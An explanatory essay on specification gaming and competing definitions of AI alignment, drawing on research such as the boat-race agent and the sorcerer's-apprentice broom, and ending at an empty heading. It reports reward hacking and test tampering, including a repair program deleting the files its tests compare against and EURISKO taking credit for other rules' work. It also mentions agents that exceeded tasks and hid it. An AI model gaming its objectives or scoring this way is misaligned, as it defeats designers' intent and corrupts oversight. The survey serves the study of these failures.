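# When AI systems do the task they were given in ways their designers did not expect

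## What designers mean, what they specify and what the system does

The alignment problem is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its designers or users intend. It comes up even when the task is narrow and the system is good at it. Designers have to express their intention in a form that a computer can act on, such as a rule, a score or a written instruction. If that form leaves something out, or measures something slightly different from what the designers care about, a capable system can do very well by that standard and still produce a result that nobody wanted.

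In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) class such cases as accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the finished system does something harmful and unexpected. They point out that almost every branch of engineering has such accidents. Machine learning adds a difficulty because the designers supply a goal and leave the system to find the method, so they often do not know beforehand what it will be.

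The intended goal is what designers or users want from the system, including conditions they never stated. The specification is the goal as the system receives it, and the behaviour is what the system then does. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a Georgetown University briefing for policymakers, call these the ideal, design and revealed specifications. Their example is a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in a new place within a certain time, without the mug or anything else being broken. The designer might write a formula that favours keeping some distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. Because that formula has no term for the state of the mug, a robot that put it in the right place on time but cracked it by banging it down would get full marks.

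*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) expresses the distinction mathematically. It presents a set of small test worlds for agents, meaning AI systems that take actions over many steps. Each world has two scoring functions. The agent receives R but never sees R\*, which captures what the researchers want. If R and R\* are identical and the agent still does badly, it has failed at its task. If they differ, an agent can excel at R and do badly at R\*. Most of the difficulty outside a test world is that nobody has R\* written down.

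### How a goal gets into a system

The oldest way to specify what a system should do is to write rules by hand. If a programmer tells a mail filter to delete every message that contains a certain phrase, the filter will also delete a message from a colleague who quotes the phrase to complain about it. The specification here is the text of the program, so anyone who can read the program can inspect it.

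In machine learning, the designer writes an objective function instead. Rudner and Toner describe this as a mathematical expression that takes a large value when the system performs badly and a small one when it performs well. Training adjusts the numbers inside the system little by little to lower this value. To build a program that picks out the tiles showing a traffic light in an online puzzle, for example, a designer can collect old puzzles and train the program to reduce the share of tiles it gets wrong, without having to describe what a traffic light looks like.

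Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, sets out the procedure. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new situation. What the agent learns to maximise is the total over the long run rather than the next payment. In the simplest case, where the task ends at some final step T, the total from step t onwards is

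G(t) = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T).

A reward is meant to convey what the designer wants achieved, leaving the agent to work out how. Researchers have taught robots to walk by making the reward proportional to forward motion. An agent that should leave a maze quickly often gets −1 for every step it spends inside. For chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* warns against adding a reward for capturing pieces, because the agent might learn to capture them even at the cost of losing the game.

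Simulated evolution uses a fitness function instead of a reward. A computer copies a population of candidate programs with small random changes, scores each one with the fitness function and breeds from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. The paper collects stories from researchers in the field, including a category about fitness functions that did not match what the experimenter intended.

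When a goal is easier to recognise than to write as a formula, designers can use human ratings. People compare several outputs and pick the best, a second program learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports an early attempt to use this method to teach a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) to summarise articles.

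The most familiar way to specify a task today is to type an instruction, which the system follows because it was trained to. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) points out that predicting the next piece of text on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The researchers therefore used human preferences as a reward to retrain GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. How such a system responds to a request depends on two earlier specifications, the prediction objective and the human preferences, and the request can omit a condition as easily as a formula can.

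### The boat that did not finish the race

The best-known example of this gap comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was training reinforcement learning agents on computer games, including CoastRunners, in which the player races a boat against others. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats, and this was the goal the researchers intended. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems handle racing games.

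The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear a while after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a wide circle there, timed to hit all three just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat can reach by completing the course normally.

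The specification differed from the intention before any training took place, because the researchers used the game's score as a stand-in for finishing the race. Nothing malfunctioned after that. The agent maximised the score, so its behaviour matched the specification almost perfectly. The researchers had taken the faulty score from the game's makers, for whom it presumably worked well enough because human players already know what a race is for.

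In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They place the fault in the task specification, not in the learning algorithm, which worked as it should. They describe the points as a shaping reward, which is an extra reward for steps towards the real objective. OpenAI's account differs, because in it the game gave no direct reward for getting round the course that the points could have supplemented.

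Leike and colleagues rebuilt the situation on a small grid to test whether it depended on the odd layout of one game. Their agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the hidden score counts clockwise travel minus anticlockwise travel over 100 steps. The agent can get as many points by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile as by driving round the track. Two quite different learning algorithms, trained in this environment for a million steps per run, both learned to step back and forth. The researchers expected this, because neither algorithm has any mechanism for guessing the intention behind the reward. They also addressed the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent by a score it cannot see, replying that real designers will often have a reward that does not capture everything they want and need to avoid agents that follow such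 a reward to the letter.

Nearly nine years after the post, Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalled Amodei's reaction to the boat: "It explains the safety problem". By then the two had helped to found Anthropic, another AI company, and Clark argued that there is no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a reward that merely correlates with being helpful. He seems right about the structure, since in both cases training raises a number that stands in for something else. But the gap between that number and what people want is probably a good deal smaller for a reward that engineers derive from thousands of human judgements than for a count of targets in a lagoon.

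### Bugs, lack of skill, misuse and malice

AI systems go wrong in other ways too, and the remedies differ. In an ordinary software bug, the code fails to carry out the specification its authors meant to give. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* contains a memorable one. A code change flipped the sign of the reward while the researchers slept, and since they had told their raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write nothing else. A second effect of the same bug kept the text fluent. Correcting a sign cured the problem. No such correction was available for the boat, because the game computed its score exactly as its makers intended. (The line blurs when a system learns to exploit a bug in its own test environment, and Lehman and colleagues give those cases a category of their own.)

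Some failures come from a lack of skill rather than a faulty reward. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one cell, and some of the agents ran straight at the lava. The reward was correct, but the agents were bad at the new map. Leike and colleagues note that an agent earns more reward by overcoming this sort of weakness, so training encourages it to improve, whereas a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault.

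Misuse means that a person uses a working system to do harm, as when a fraudster has a language model write convincing letters from a bank. A designer can also be malicious, as when someone trains a program to disable hospital computers and it disables them. In both cases the system does what somebody intended, and the harm comes from that intention. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* separates failures of design, specification or behaviour from the malicious or careless use of a system that functions correctly. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, lists the boat as unintentional and under system failures, which is a separate category from malicious actors and misuse.

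An agent can exploit a flaw in its reward without any ill will. Amodei and colleagues write that, from the agent's point of view, the flaw is just how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy.

Surprise is not a reliable sign of failure either. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, surprised human experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place this move on the same spectrum as what the boat did. In both cases a system found a solution its designers had not thought of, and whether they welcomed it depended on the specification. A designer who ruled out every unexpected method would also lose the good ones.

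### Why designers use proxies at all

The score in CoastRunners was a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the intended goal, usually because they cannot measure the goal directly. Here they could probably have measured the goal itself, or something closer to it, but the score was already available.

A learning algorithm needs frequent numerical feedback on its performance. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an office. The ideal measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designer uses a measure that is quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. In the summarising experiment, the researchers had at most 60,000 human labels, while training ran for two million episodes.

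Limited perception is another obstacle. The office robot can only check whether a room is clean through its cameras, so a reward for a clean room tends to become a reward for seeing no mess. Tasks that require a long series of decisions are also difficult, because an agent rewarded only at the end may hardly ever receive a reward. Designers are therefore tempted to reward intermediate steps, which is how a chess program comes to earn points for captures despite the textbook's warning.

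Proxies often work. Rudner and Toner observe that machine learning had advanced most on tasks where a good enough proxy was easy to find. Making few errors on a fixed set of labelled pictures is a usable proxy for recognising any picture correctly, and predicting the next word turned out to be a powerful but imperfect proxy for giving a sensible reply. Good proxies are harder to find when the task is more complex and when there are more situations the designer failed to foresee.

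Designers have alternatives to writing a proxy by hand. OpenAI suggested that the boat agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. That works where people can demonstrate what they want, but Rudner and Toner note that designers often want machines to do things people cannot. Human ratings work for more tasks, but a rating is also a proxy. After training on 60,000 labels, the summarising model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news articles. The raters still preferred its output to the human-written reference summaries in 96 percent of comparisons for the posts and 84 percent for the news.

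The researchers had asked the raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying. They suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copied sentences, which is quick to do. Copying did keep the model's summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 of its news summaries themselves, 29 were accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model that had learned from human-written examples and paraphrased more freely.

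## How the alignment problem was stated in 2018

People worried about machines carrying out the wrong purpose long before 2018, when several researchers tried to define the problem precisely. Their definitions agree on easy cases but differ on whose goals count, whether to judge a system by its motives or its results, and how capable it has to be before the question matters.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early version of the warning. He wrote that if people use a machine that acts so fast and irrevocably that they cannot step in before it has finished, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

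The condition about stepping in is important because, as Wiener pointed out, the power to stop a machine is no help to someone who does not yet know that it needs stopping. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have ended six months earlier. This could happen even if nothing in the factory were intelligent. Another example is a machine that learns from war games when to push the button in a real war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Reports for defence policymakers raised the worry about military uses again in 2018. Wiener also mentioned the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water while his master is away and nearly drowns.

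### Mickey's broom

Nate Soares used the same tale in a March 2018 interview with the magazine Nautilus, *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”*. Soares then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to control advanced AI. Soares said the version in the 1940 Disney film *Fantasia* was a better picture of AI going wrong than a robot uprising. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. The broom does this without rebelling, because flooding the workshop is a very good way to make sure that the cauldron is full.

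Soares had worked the example out more fully in a talk at Google, published as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Mickey in effect writes a program with this scoring function:

U(broom) = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty.

A score that captured what Mickey cares about would have more terms. Soares suggests −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, +0.2 if the whole thing is funny, "and a whole lot more". The missing terms are one difficulty, and another is that the program looks for actions that maximize the expected score. Even when the program calculates a 99.9 percent chance that the cauldron is full, another bucket can raise that chance slightly, since the cauldron might have a leak. The goal looked modest but has no natural stopping point, so the broom keeps pouring.

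In the interview, Soares divided the alignment problem into two parts. The first is choosing a direction for a system, meaning an objective whose pursuit will turn out well. This gets harder as systems find cleverer strategies in more complicated surroundings. The second is knowing how to point a highly capable system in the chosen direction. Soares considered pointing the more important problem, but also the more abstract one. The broom illustrates only the choice of direction, because Mickey successfully "aimed" it, as Soares said. To illustrate the pointing problem, Soares used natural selection, which rewarded reproduction but produced people who use birth control.

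### An assistant that means well

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (7 April 2018) gave a shorter definition, under which an AI counts as aligned when it is trying to do what the operator wants. To solve the alignment problem, developers would have to work out how to make powerful AI that meets this condition. Christiano warned that this definition was much narrower than some other uses of the term.

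Christiano's model of an aligned AI is a human assistant who is doing their best. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not realise that a side effect is bad, and still count as aligned. Suppose the assistant buys apples because they believe the operator likes them, when the operator in fact prefers oranges. Christiano calls this aligned because the assistant is trying to do what the operator wants and is only wrong about what that is. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned. An aligned assistant would also consider whether to ask about the fruit first, given how much the choice matters and how annoying the question would be.

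Christiano conceded that the definition was "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for a machine to try. Christiano thought it a mistake to equate a machine's aim with the objective that training optimised, for much the same reason that it is wrong to describe people as trying to maximise their number of descendants. He found "what the operator wants" even more troublesome, and considered clarifying it part of the problem. If an assistant is too limited to recognise the operator or communicate with them, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned.

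Christiano had earlier called the alignment problem "the AI control problem", a phrase he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Control also includes coping with an AI that has the wrong preferences, for example by locking it in a very secure box. Christiano used "alignment" to mean avoiding the wrong preferences in the first place.

### A number for misalignment

In June Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, gave a mathematical definition. They assume that the agent maximises a utility function, here written u(agent), which assigns a number to each possible course of events. The designer has a utility function too, u(designer). The misalignment between them is

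E[ |u(designer) − u(agent)| ],

the average size of the difference over the courses of events that the agent's own behaviour would bring about. Two adjustments come first. The designer cares about the state of the world, while the agent knows only what it has done and perceived, so Everitt and Hutter replace the designer's utility with its expected value given what the agent has done and perceived. They also rescale both functions so that the choice of units makes no difference.

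From this they derive a bound:

value to the designer ≥ the agent's success by its own utility function − misalignment.

The proof is that the value to the designer and the agent's success are both averages over the same events, and two such averages cannot differ by more than the average difference between the values being averaged.

Soares's numbers illustrate the bound if his terms are added up without the rescaling. A broom that fills the cauldron and floods the workshop scores 1 by its own function and 1 − 10 = −9 by Mickey's. The misalignment is 10, so the bound, −9 ≥ 1 − 10, holds with equality. A weaker broom that runs the same program but breaks down as soon as the cauldron is full scores 1 by both functions, so its misalignment is zero. Its function still lacks a penalty for flooding, but this adds nothing to the average because the broom never floods the workshop.

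Everitt and Hutter describe most AI systems of the time as misaligned, because optimising the reward functions to the extreme would have served the designers badly, but still useful, because the systems had neither the intelligence nor the physical means to go that far. The bound allows for this, since it sets only a minimum on how useful an agent is. Everitt and Hutter did not expect misaligned systems to remain useful once they became highly intelligent.

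### DeepMind's two statements

In September 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and others at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the division into ideal, design and revealed specifications that Rudner and Toner later used in their example of the robot and mug. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) calls these the designers' "wishes", the "blueprint" they build from, and the "behaviour", meaning whatever objective best describes what happens. A gap between wishes and blueprint is now often called outer misalignment, and a gap between blueprint and behaviour inner misalignment.

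These are close to Soares's two problems, except that the revealed specification is an observer's description, so nobody has to decide what the system is trying to do. The scheme therefore works even for a system as simple as the boat in CoastRunners.

What the blueprint includes is less settled. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts the training environment and the learning algorithm as part of the specification, along with the reward. Suppose Mickey used a reward that penalised flooding but trained his broom only in rooms with a floor drain, and the broom then flooded a room without one. If the blueprint is only the reward, the broom's behaviour departed from it. If the blueprint also includes the training environment, the mistake was already in it, because Mickey chose the wrong rooms.

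The second DeepMind statement came in November, from some of the researchers who had built the gridworlds. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that follow the user's intentions. They argued that an agent can tell a welcome surprise, such as AlphaGo's 37th move, from an unwelcome one only if it understands those intentions.

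Their definition applies to systems of any ability. They point out that misaligned objectives were already in everyday use, since researchers routinely scored translation programs with a formula called BLEU, and a program that optimises BLEU directly produces degenerate output. The problem is harder in some cases than in others. A complex task involves more details of the user's intentions. A robot arm has fewer ways to do harm than an agent with a web browser, and choosing music offers fewer chances for disaster than cleaning a room. A more capable agent is more likely to surprise its user but also better at avoiding unsafe situations.

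Leike and colleagues proposed learning the reward from the user's feedback, much as the summarising experiment did. Their proposal assumes that a program can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They did not claim that the approach was certain to succeed.

### The same flood under each definition

| Statement | Whose goals count | What it compares or judges | Does it need a very capable system? | Verdict on the broom |
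|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | The people using the machine | The purpose they put into it | No, only one they cannot stop in time | Wrong purpose, noticed too late |
| Soares in Nautilus | "We", not further defined | The chosen direction, and whether the system follows it | The danger lies with highly capable systems | Well aimed at a bad target |
| Christiano | The operator | Motives | Concerned with powerful systems, may mean nothing for very weak ones | Depends what the broom is trying to do |
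| Everitt and Hutter | The designer: a person, organisation or country | Two utility functions, averaged over what the agent does | No, though the harm grows with ability | Badly misaligned |
| DeepMind's three specifications | The designers | Wishes, blueprint and behaviour | No | Blueprint departs from wishes |
| Leike and colleagues | A single user | Behaviour | No | Not aligned |

Nobody in this table thinks the flood is a good result. Two imaginary brooms that cause exactly the same flood show where they disagree. The literal broom runs the program U(broom) and has no other aim. The sincere broom is trying to do what Mickey wants, but has somehow come to believe that he likes a cauldron to overflow.

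Under Christiano's definition, the literal broom is misaligned and the sincere one is aligned but bad at its job. Everitt and Hutter's formula seems to give the same answer, because the sincere broom has Mickey's own utility function and fails because of a false belief. For Leike and colleagues, both brooms fail because neither behaves as the user intends. DeepMind's three specifications do not distinguish the brooms by behaviour either, so an investigator would have to look at how Mickey built each one.

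In the film, Mickey tries to stop the broom and cannot, which is a little evidence about whether it is trying to do what he wants. A broom that was trying to would take his attempts as a fairly strong sign that he wanted it to stop, so Christiano would probably have to class this one as misaligned. But perhaps the broom cannot recognise Mickey at all, in which case Christiano's caveat applies and the question has no clear answer.

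The sincere broom needs better information about Mickey's wishes, but that information would not help the literal broom, whose program makes no use of it. A definition based on behaviour does not distinguish the two, but people can check behaviour, and in 2018 nobody had a reliable way to check motives. The line between being wrong about what someone wants and wanting something else is also hard to draw. A broom that was mistaken about everything Mickey cared about would be hard to tell from one that had never tried to please him.

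### Whose goals count

Mickey is the broom's programmer, operator and user, so the example doesn't show whose wishes a system should follow when those are different people. The workshop also belongs to the sorcerer, who might have forbidden Mickey to use magic. If the broom had then filled the cauldron and left the floor dry, as Mickey wished, Christiano's definition and that of Leike and colleagues would both count it as aligned, because the sorcerer is neither its operator nor its user.

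Leike and colleagues set aside what they call the "preference payload", meaning whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine those of several people, and when it ought to disobey. They left these questions out of their paper "despite their obvious importance" and claimed that their method would work for any answer. In his MIRI talk, Soares gave a reason for leaving such questions until later. He saw little point in worrying about the wrong people getting advanced AI first while even the right people could not get good results from it. He said that if someone handed him a box that could find the input that maximises any mathematical function, he would not know how to use it to develop a new technology without causing a catastrophe.

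Commenting on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a forum post announcing the DeepMind paper, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of such proposals, argued that even the case of one user was more complicated than it looked. He said people's judgement is reliable only in circumstances fairly close to those they know, and a powerful AI might change their surroundings quickly. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said the paper dealt with one agent and one user because he and his colleagues considered that the hardest technical part. Dai still objected, describing a user whose preferences make sense in familiar situations but are close to random elsewhere, and an agent that faithfully pursues them in unfamiliar ones. That agent would count as aligned under a simple definition, though many people would disagree. Dai was willing to accept the single-user problem as practice for the full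 one, provided Leike and his colleagues presented it that way.

### Doubts about whether this was a special problem

In *We're told to fear robots*, published in Popular Science in spring 2018, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that alignment was ordinary engineering. He called the stories about literal-minded machines "self-refuting" because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. Separately, he argued that a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant. Engineers develop real AI step by step, he wrote, design it to meet several conditions at once and test it before use, as they do with any other technology. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers do not talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building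 bridges.

Russell's remark can support the opposite conclusion. If safety is part of what "bridge" means, then a builder who has not worked out how to keep the bridge up has not finished. In a passage that Soares read out in his Google talk, Russell warned that the objective people give a machine may not match human values, which are very hard to define. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind also used the bridge comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and concluded that safety should be central to AI design instead of being left to a few specialists.

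Soares's own reply was that some kinds of engineering leave less room for error than others. Rockets and aeroplanes both depend on materials and aerodynamics, but a far higher proportion of rockets explode, because they operate under greater stress and small faults are more likely to destroy them. A space probe is harder still, because engineers can send it corrected software only if the antenna, the receiver and the code that installs corrections all work. Soares thought that an AI smarter than its makers would be like the probe, so his argument answers Pinker only for such systems. OpenAI discovered its boat's behaviour in an experiment, where it hurt nobody, which is roughly how Pinker said engineering works.

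The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*, doubted that people would reliably refrain from building something dangerous. He pointed out that they had built nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time, and argued that AI is harder to contain because anyone can copy code. But he strongly disagreed that alignment was the most pressing problem facing humanity, because he expected more ordinary threats to arrive sooner.

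According to Fortune (2018), Pinker had said on a podcast that if Elon Musk were serious about the AI threat, he would stop making self-driving cars. Musk retorted that Pinker had confused narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, with general AI, which would have vastly more computing power and an open-ended goal. Soares agreed with Musk. When asked whether the narrow systems of the time could endanger people, he answered "Not today" and said that no self-driving car was going to become a general intelligence.

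So Pinker and his opponents largely agreed that narrow systems were not the threat. Narrow systems had the same defect, as the boat and the BLEU score show, but a bad score in a game or a clumsy translation does little damage. This reassurance may not hold under Wiener's condition, which is that people cannot interrupt the machine in time. A narrow system can meet that condition if it acts faster than its operators can follow and its actions are hard to undo.

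### The definitions in 2025 and 2026

No single definition became standard. Christiano's is still used, under the more exact name "intent alignment", which Christiano used in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. People who want to distinguish motives from results now contrast it with "outcome alignment". Posts on the forum that carries the essay were still linking to the essay in September 2026. One such post, from August 2026, proposed tests for the OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

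*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses engineering terms instead. Specification means defining how a system should behave, and validation means making sure that the specification meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society". This includes the people whom the 2018 definitions left out. The simplest case is still a single user. Even if that person's preferences are clear and fixed, a small error in the specification can lead to unacceptable results if the system optimises for its literal wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats that warning and adds that failures of specification and validation have since contributed to real incidents, including some that involved psychosis and suicide among users.

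Including society does not require everyone to agree on what is good. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell answered the objection that no universal set of human values exists by saying that nobody he knew in the field planned to put one into a machine.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) keeps the distinction between the goal people have and the goal they specify, but adds that a difference between the two does not by itself make a specification unsafe. Whether it is unsafe depends on the task, the surroundings and what the system can do. Mickey's formula, for example, would have done no harm in a workshop with a good drain. After a failure, investigators still have to find out whether the fault lay in the specification, the learning, the execution or some combination.

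## Goals that leave something out and goals that can be met by a loophole

When the specification is at fault, the problem usually takes one of two forms, which Amodei and colleagues distinguished in 2016. A negative side effect occurs when a system, while pursuing its goal, harms something the specification did not mention. Reward hacking occurs when a system exploits an easy solution that fully satisfies the specification but defeats its purpose.

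Amodei and colleagues illustrate side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. A goal that covers only one feature of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may do a lot of damage to save a little time. Amodei and colleagues expect unplanned changes to do harm more often than good, since people have generally arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

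*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrates reward hacking with an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make new ones. One way to distinguish reward hacking from a harmful side effect is to ask whether the task got done. A robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room has still moved the box, but a cleaning robot that closes its eyes leaves the office dirty. Both failures can happen at once. If a robot spills coffee to earn points for mopping it up, it is hacking its reward, and the stained carpet is a side effect.

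### Two collections from 2018

Researchers had shared such stories for decades, mostly by word of mouth. When a fitness function goes wrong, researchers normally fix it, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. In March 2018, Lehman and colleagues published 32 of these stories. They had sent a call to mailing lists on simulated evolution, received 90 submissions, and made the people whose stories were chosen co-authors. The published stories include faulty fitness functions, exploited bugs, and legitimate solutions that were better than anyone had expected.

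A month later Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind merged several existing lists into one public spreadsheet, with 30 examples and a form for sending in more. By April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60. The list includes only clear instances of specification gaming, not behaviour that was merely surprising or poor. Krakovna found it useful in arguments because people who hear a single example tend to reply that the designer should have closed that loophole, which is harder to say after hearing fifty.

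Neither collection shows how often specifications fail. Lehman and his colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" selection, and people send Krakovna only their failures. Lehman and his colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended, but this is an impression, and they suggest a survey to check it.

A newer catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI-testing organisation METR, instead lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this. These scores would not make sense for the older cases, because the systems in them did not know what their designers wanted.

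### Six cases

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple networks driving the joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so his fitness function was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the first runs produced tall, stiff creatures that fell over, some of them turning somersaults to travel farther. A tall body starts with potential energy, and falling turns this into speed, which counted the same as speed from walking. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

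*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes training a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. An agent rewarded only for stacking never learned the task, so the researchers added smaller rewards for earlier steps, such as 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for stacking. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that the arm must then be holding it. In one version, they calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over, which presumably raised that point without lifting the brick. In another, the agent would not stack the brick because it would have stopped earning the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

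The original paper mentions flipping the brick in only part of one sentence, in a list of mishaps. The agent did learn to stack when given better intermediate rewards. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face, which makes one faulty part of the reward sound like the whole reward.

The paused game appears in Murphy (2013), *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, a paper for a joke conference that describes a real program. Murphy wanted the program to play Nintendo games without being told their rules. He assumed that winning always means some number going up. The program takes a short recording of a person playing and finds combinations of the console's 2,048 bytes of memory whose values tend to rise. It then searches for button presses that make those values rise further.

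This worked well on Super Mario Bros. In Tetris, where the player has to fit falling pieces into complete rows, the program piled them up badly and completed no rows. Murphy suspected it did this because placing a piece immediately earns a few points. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused. The measure gave no credit for playing on, and a paused game apparently ranked higher on it than a lost one.

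In 1997 Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design software for the braking cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. He wanted a quick but gentle stop, and the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved programs were applying a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as an old car's mileage counter does. The simulator therefore recorded no stress in a landing that would presumably have torn the aircraft apart.

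GenProg repairs faulty software by making random changes to it and breeding from the versions that pass the most tests. In one set of experiments, the tests compared each version's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many versions got perfect scores at once, though they were still plainly broken. One version had deleted the text files, and the test code gave every version a perfect score when it had nothing to compare.

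The oldest case is in Lenat, *EURISKO* (1983), which describes a program that invented its own rules of thumb and gave each a worth of up to 1,000 based on how useful it had proved. One of the first rules it made soon reached 999, and Lenat could not at first understand why. Whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got credit for the work of other rules. Preventing this was difficult because the rules could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

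In the last two cases the system interfered with the scoring itself. Amodei and colleagues warned in general terms that an agent with enough freedom of action could do this, because something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute every reward, and the agent could tamper with it.

All six accounts come from people close to the work, but none is a controlled experiment. Murphy, Lenat and the brick-stacking researchers reported their own observations in papers, though Lenat gave only a single paragraph and no data. The falling creatures, the landing software and the deleted file are anecdotes in the 2018 collection. Sims and Feldt helped write that collection, so their two anecdotes are first-hand, though told more than twenty years after the events.

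### Closing one loophole at a time

Designers can usually fix these problems in small experiments. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg's users eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the tests or forbidding certain actions. But it can take several attempts. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the creatures on how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, and some seemed to jump nearly ten times better than before. They turned out to be long poles with a heavy head, which kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot into the air.

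A group of physicists worked with the computer scientist William Punch to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, but the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model of the forces, but the next results broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Another search designed an optical system twice as good as earlier ones, except that one lens was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues conclude that fitness functions often leave out what experts know without thinking about it, because it never occurs to the experts that anyone would propose a solution that violates it. The thick lens doesn't fit neatly into either of the two categories from 2016. It focused light without breaking a rule or exploiting a bug, but it failed to meet a condition that nobody had stated.

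### Discovery or loophole?

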